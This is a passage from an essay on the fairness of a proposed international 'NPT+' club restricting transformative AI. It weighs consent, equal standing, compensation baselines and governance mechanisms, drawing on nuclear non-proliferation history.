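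The difficulty is whether states would accept the deal freely. Singh (1998), a senior adviser to India's prime minister, raised this problem in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* while defending India's nuclear tests. He objected that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty could not take effect until India and 43 other states had joined, calling this a "coercive clause" that tried to impose obligations on an unwilling state. But the clause also let India block the treaty, and India never signed. An AI club could apply much more pressure by cutting off chips and access to models.

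Suppose a country's prospects are worth 100 with ordinary trade in chips and AI services. They fall to 90 if it signs the club's agreement, because it gives up its own AI programme but keeps access to the club's models. They fall to 70 if it refuses and the club cuts it off. The government will sign because 90 is better than 70, but the country will still be 10 worse off than before the offer. Export controls reduce the compensation needed to win a signature, so an amount that is enough to make a country sign may still be unfair.

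Some conditions are reasonable even if refusing them leaves a state worse off. A shop can refuse to sell explosives to anyone without a licence, and that doesn't make every licence application involuntary. One test is whether the club would withhold the same thing for safety reasons if it had no agreement to promote. It might well refuse to sell thousands of advanced chips to a state that rejected inspection. Cutting off a hospital's diagnostic service would do little for safety, so its main purpose would be to make the state worse off for refusing.

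Consent would mean more if states that refused to sign could still buy low-risk AI services on ordinary terms. If this access raised the value of refusing from 70 to 88, signing a deal worth 90 would be much better evidence that the terms were acceptable. This access would also weaken the club's bargaining position, so a club might not allow it.

Consent should also be informed. States that joined the NPT knew roughly what a nuclear weapon could do, while a state that renounces transformative AI can only guess what it is giving up. An Egyptian ambassador complained that Middle Eastern states felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized" under the NPT. An AI agreement could produce the same resentment even if every member kept its word, because the technology might turn out to be worth far more than anyone expected.

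### Equal standing and a voice

Some critics of the nuclear order would say that payment doesn't address what makes exclusion unfair. They believe states have equal standing, so a rule that permanently divides them into ranks is wrong however rich the lower rank becomes. They also think states should help write the rules that bind them.

Singh wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all states. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made five other states safer. He also pointed out that nuclear-armed allies protected many states without nuclear weapons, while Africa and southern Asia had neither the weapons nor that protection.

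Singh was also justifying a decision that raised India to the rank of the nuclear powers and left most other states where they were. A government can use the language of equality to excuse something it wanted to do anyway. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that India was more secure militarily before the tests than it had been ten years earlier, and that its own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

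However, Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states with no interest in nuclear weapons make the same complaint. She considers whether the complaint is just "cheap talk", since the NPT has survived decades of it. She answers that states that support the treaty have refused stronger inspections, stricter withdrawal rules or shared control of fuel production because they think the new burdens would fall unfairly on them. She accepts that security fears and economic interests also play a part.

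Müller describes a similar pattern, in which Western states resolved a dispute among themselves over nuclear exports by agreeing on common rules, but the same dispute with the Non-Aligned Movement blocked most attempts to tighten the treaty. Unfairness seems to make states withhold cooperation from a regime more often than it makes them leave. Losing that cooperation could seriously harm an AI club that needed other states to report smuggled chips or stolen models.

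At the UN in September 2026, developing countries asked for a voice in AI governance. Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the annual debate, up from five in 2022, The Straits Times reported. The Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister said that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had not adequately helped to shape. The prime minister of Belize warned of dependence on technologies and rules "designed elsewhere", and Secretary-General Guterres said that developing nations should have an equal voice. These speakers asked for influence and a share of the benefits, rather than payment for staying out of frontier AI.

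Ryan, writing for the Toda Institute, makes a related criticism of Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. A closed group can't easily check for dangers outside its borders, and states that had no part in its rules have less reason to follow them. Many developing countries are also among the most exposed to biological and cyber attacks, because their health systems and cyber defences are weak. Ryan prefers institutions as broad as the NPT and the IAEA. But nearly every state has joined the NPT and the complaint about unequal rank remains, so a club open to every state could still give most of them inferior status.

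Benefit-sharing can reinforce that position. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that it is becoming part of the rivalry between the United States and China, with poorer countries pressed to choose a supplier. They cite global health, where countries that provide genetic material for research usually don't get the benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. They admit that appeals to global justice have barely influenced decisions about AI, and look instead to countries with bargaining power. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and might demand better terms for others as well as itself. But when India had similar leverage over nuclear suppliers in 2008, it obtained an exemption for itself.

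### Does greater safety cancel the debt?

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford (2011), a former American non-proliferation official, gives the clearest argument that exclusion can be justified. He argues that nuclear weapons could threaten humanity's survival, so an unequal arrangement that prevents disaster is "a perfectly good solution". Letting more countries have the weapons would be fairer in a sense, but also more dangerous. He thinks non-proliferation would be justified even if the nuclear powers never disarmed. Nye (2022) likewise argues that in the long term all countries gain more from a strong non-proliferation regime than from having their own arsenals.

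Ford makes a good case for unequal possession, but that doesn't mean the holders owe nothing. Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries. If a captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save a ship, everyone whose property survives must help pay for it. Suppose the ship and all its cargo were worth 100, including the 10 thrown overboard. Everyone bears a tenth of what they had at stake. The merchant was saved too, so the merchant bears 1 of the loss and receives the other 9 from the rest.

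Club members could reply that they also pay for safety, through inspections, export controls and research. These costs could reduce the compensation they owe. But members would keep the profits and power that come from holding the technology, and they could charge more for it because excluded states couldn't compete. The argument also assumes that the club makes the world safer. If members keep racing one another, excluded states may give up the technology without becoming safer.

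### Why a permanent club is harder to justify than the NPT

Tannenwald thinks unequal rules can be legitimate if the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is the promise to disarm, which makes the inequality temporary. Its end "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Foreign Policy In Focus reports William Walker's argument that the nuclear powers hold their weapons as "a temporary trust", with disarmament as the lasting goal. Müller's *Between Power and Justice* argues that refusing to disarm violates the treaty's own principle of justice and destroys its legitimacy.

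NPT+ contains no promise that members will eventually give up transformative AI or share it with everyone, so excluded states couldn't accuse them of breaking one. But the members also couldn't defend their position as temporary, and a permanent AI club would therefore begin with less legitimacy than the NPT had in 1970. Singh objected to the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 because he thought it made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent, and his objection applies well to such a club.

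The table shows what each view would give different excluded states.

| View | Restricted party | Non-party | State that could never have built frontier AI | Does it depend on a promise to disarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the loss | Losses from its promise and from the club's controls | Losses from the club's controls | Lost access and choice of suppliers, but not lost AI profits | No |
| Pay for consent | Whatever the agreement promises | Nothing | Probably little, because it has little to trade | No |
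| Equal standing | A voice and a route out of its lower rank | A voice in rules that affect it | The same voice as other excluded states | The demand for a voice doesn't; the complaint about a broken bargain does |
| Safety comes first | Little beyond the agreed terms | Little | Little | No |

A state that could never have built frontier AI still has a claim to financial compensation, though a smaller one than a state that could have. Without the club, it might have used a freely published model or got better terms by making two suppliers compete. Its claim to a say in the rules is as strong as Germany's or Japan's, because the rules would bind it just as much.

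### Which baseline should set the amount?

A club could appear to owe less compensation by making it worse for countries to refuse to sign. In the earlier example, a country that signs is 20 better off than if it refuses and loses its chips, but only because the club has threatened to take them away. Compensation should be measured against a world without that threat, in which case the country's loss is 10.

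The political philosopher John Rawls proposed judging rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position one will occupy under them. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the idea to AI. A state that doesn't know whether it will win an AI race has reason to want rules that protect the losers. Once it expects to win, it may prefer rules that limit who can join the club. A government that didn't know whether it would be a member or excluded would be unlikely to accept a baseline that members could lower at will.

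An unrestricted race is a poor baseline too, because using it would mean compensating states for giving up reckless projects they had no right to pursue. The fairest baseline is probably a world in which states trade and build freely but all, including club members, must meet the same safety standard. Nobody can observe that world, so any figure based on it would be a negotiated estimate.

This baseline also limits how much of the added safety the club can count as a benefit to excluded states. In the example where a club halved a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, exclusion was worth 95 to a state, 4 less than a race. But suppose four of the five percentage points that the club removed came from its members no longer racing one another. If they should have stopped anyway, exclusion should be compared with a world that has the race's good outcome of 110 but only a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.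 That world is worth 103.4, so the state loses 8.4 from exclusion rather than 4.

### Does the club owe states or people?

When a state is excluded, its government loses military and bargaining power, and its people lose income and services. Letting the government keep the compensation for both would treat the people's share as the state's property. It makes more sense for the government to hold that share in trust for them and keep only what it is paid for its own promises.

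Paying in proportion to losses would also favour the rich. If exclusion cost every country 1 percent of GDP, full compensation would be $500 per person where GDP per person is $50,000, but only $10 where it is $1,000. Müller describes this dispute between need and the market. Paying according to need would do more good, but some people would get less than they had lost and others more, so part of the money would be aid rather than compensation. The club could compromise by paying the poorest people first and compensating rich countries mainly through access and influence.

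People not yet born also have a claim, since a permanent promise would bind them without their consent. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, argues that we owe future generations roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty. If a government spent its compensation within ten years, later generations would still live under the restriction but would receive none of the money. An endowment or a right to reopen the agreement would protect them better.

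A voice in decisions is harder to give to people directly, because governments usually hold the votes in international bodies. A dictator's vote may do nothing for the citizens it is supposed to represent. But denying their country a vote would punish them twice, since they would still live under the club's rules.

### What could the club offer besides money?

**Votes on the rules** would meet part of the demand for a voice. Ryan would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. He would also give the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition.

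An NPT+ club could borrow the ozone fund's voting rule and require a majority among restricted parties as well as among members. Restricted parties could then block an unfair price or a change to the grounds for suspending access, but couldn't force members to release a model. In an emergency, members could act alone for 90 days, after which both groups would have to approve any extension. Non-parties could help set safety standards without voting on the terms of an agreement they hadn't joined. Restricted parties' votes would matter much less if members alone still decided who could build transformative AI.

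**Published criteria for admission** would help the club treat similar states alike, which is how Tannenwald defines fairness. South Korean leaders resented American limits on enrichment and reprocessing partly because Japan, another close ally, was free to do both. If the published criteria applied to existing members too, such differences in treatment would be harder to defend.

Open membership criteria would also expose a contradiction in the club's purpose. If many states could meet the criteria, the technology would spread, and if none could, the offer of membership would be a pretence. Open criteria make sense only if the main danger is careless or hostile use, so that a careful state adds little risk by acquiring the technology. If every additional state with the technology is dangerous, the club should admit that it is closed and compensate excluded states on the basis that they cannot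 join.

**Review dates** would let states reconsider once they knew more about what they had given up. The NPT had one in 1995, after which its non-nuclear parties could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament. Restricted parties in an AI agreement could have even less leverage at a review, because the club's members might be far more powerful by then and the end of the agreement might frighten everyone. A better rule would keep the ban in place for a while if restricted parties voted against renewal, but raise the members' payments or tighten the limits on the members' own AI. If the members obeyed this rule, they would have a reason to keep the restricted parties satisfied.

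**Limits on the members' own AI** would probably do the most for fairness. In 2005 Nye suggested that other countries might accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the holders kept them only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, helped preserve other states' independence, and reduced their arsenals when political conditions allowed. The self-defence condition doesn't fit AI, which members would use every day to make money. The other conditions could become rules against using AI to coerce other states, strict limits on dangerous research, and regular reviews of whether members still needed their most dangerous systems.

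The same inspectors could check members and restricted parties, which would answer Tannenwald's complaint that nuclear inspections are compulsory only for states without weapons. These limits would reduce both the danger excluded states face and the members' advantage over them. Members would also resist these limits most strongly, because NPT+ appeals to great powers largely by sparing them intrusive inspection.

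Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if only some nations have transformative AI, "there is probably no way to avoid a stratified international system". They add that the advantages of scale in AI have already left small nations at the mercy of larger ones, and that this will probably continue regardless of international law. So a club would not be responsible for all the inequality between its members and other states. But a state that falls behind in an open market can still try to catch up, while a restricted party has promised not to. Votes, reviews and limits on members could make that promise easier to live with, but the restricted party would keep its lower rank while the promise lasted.
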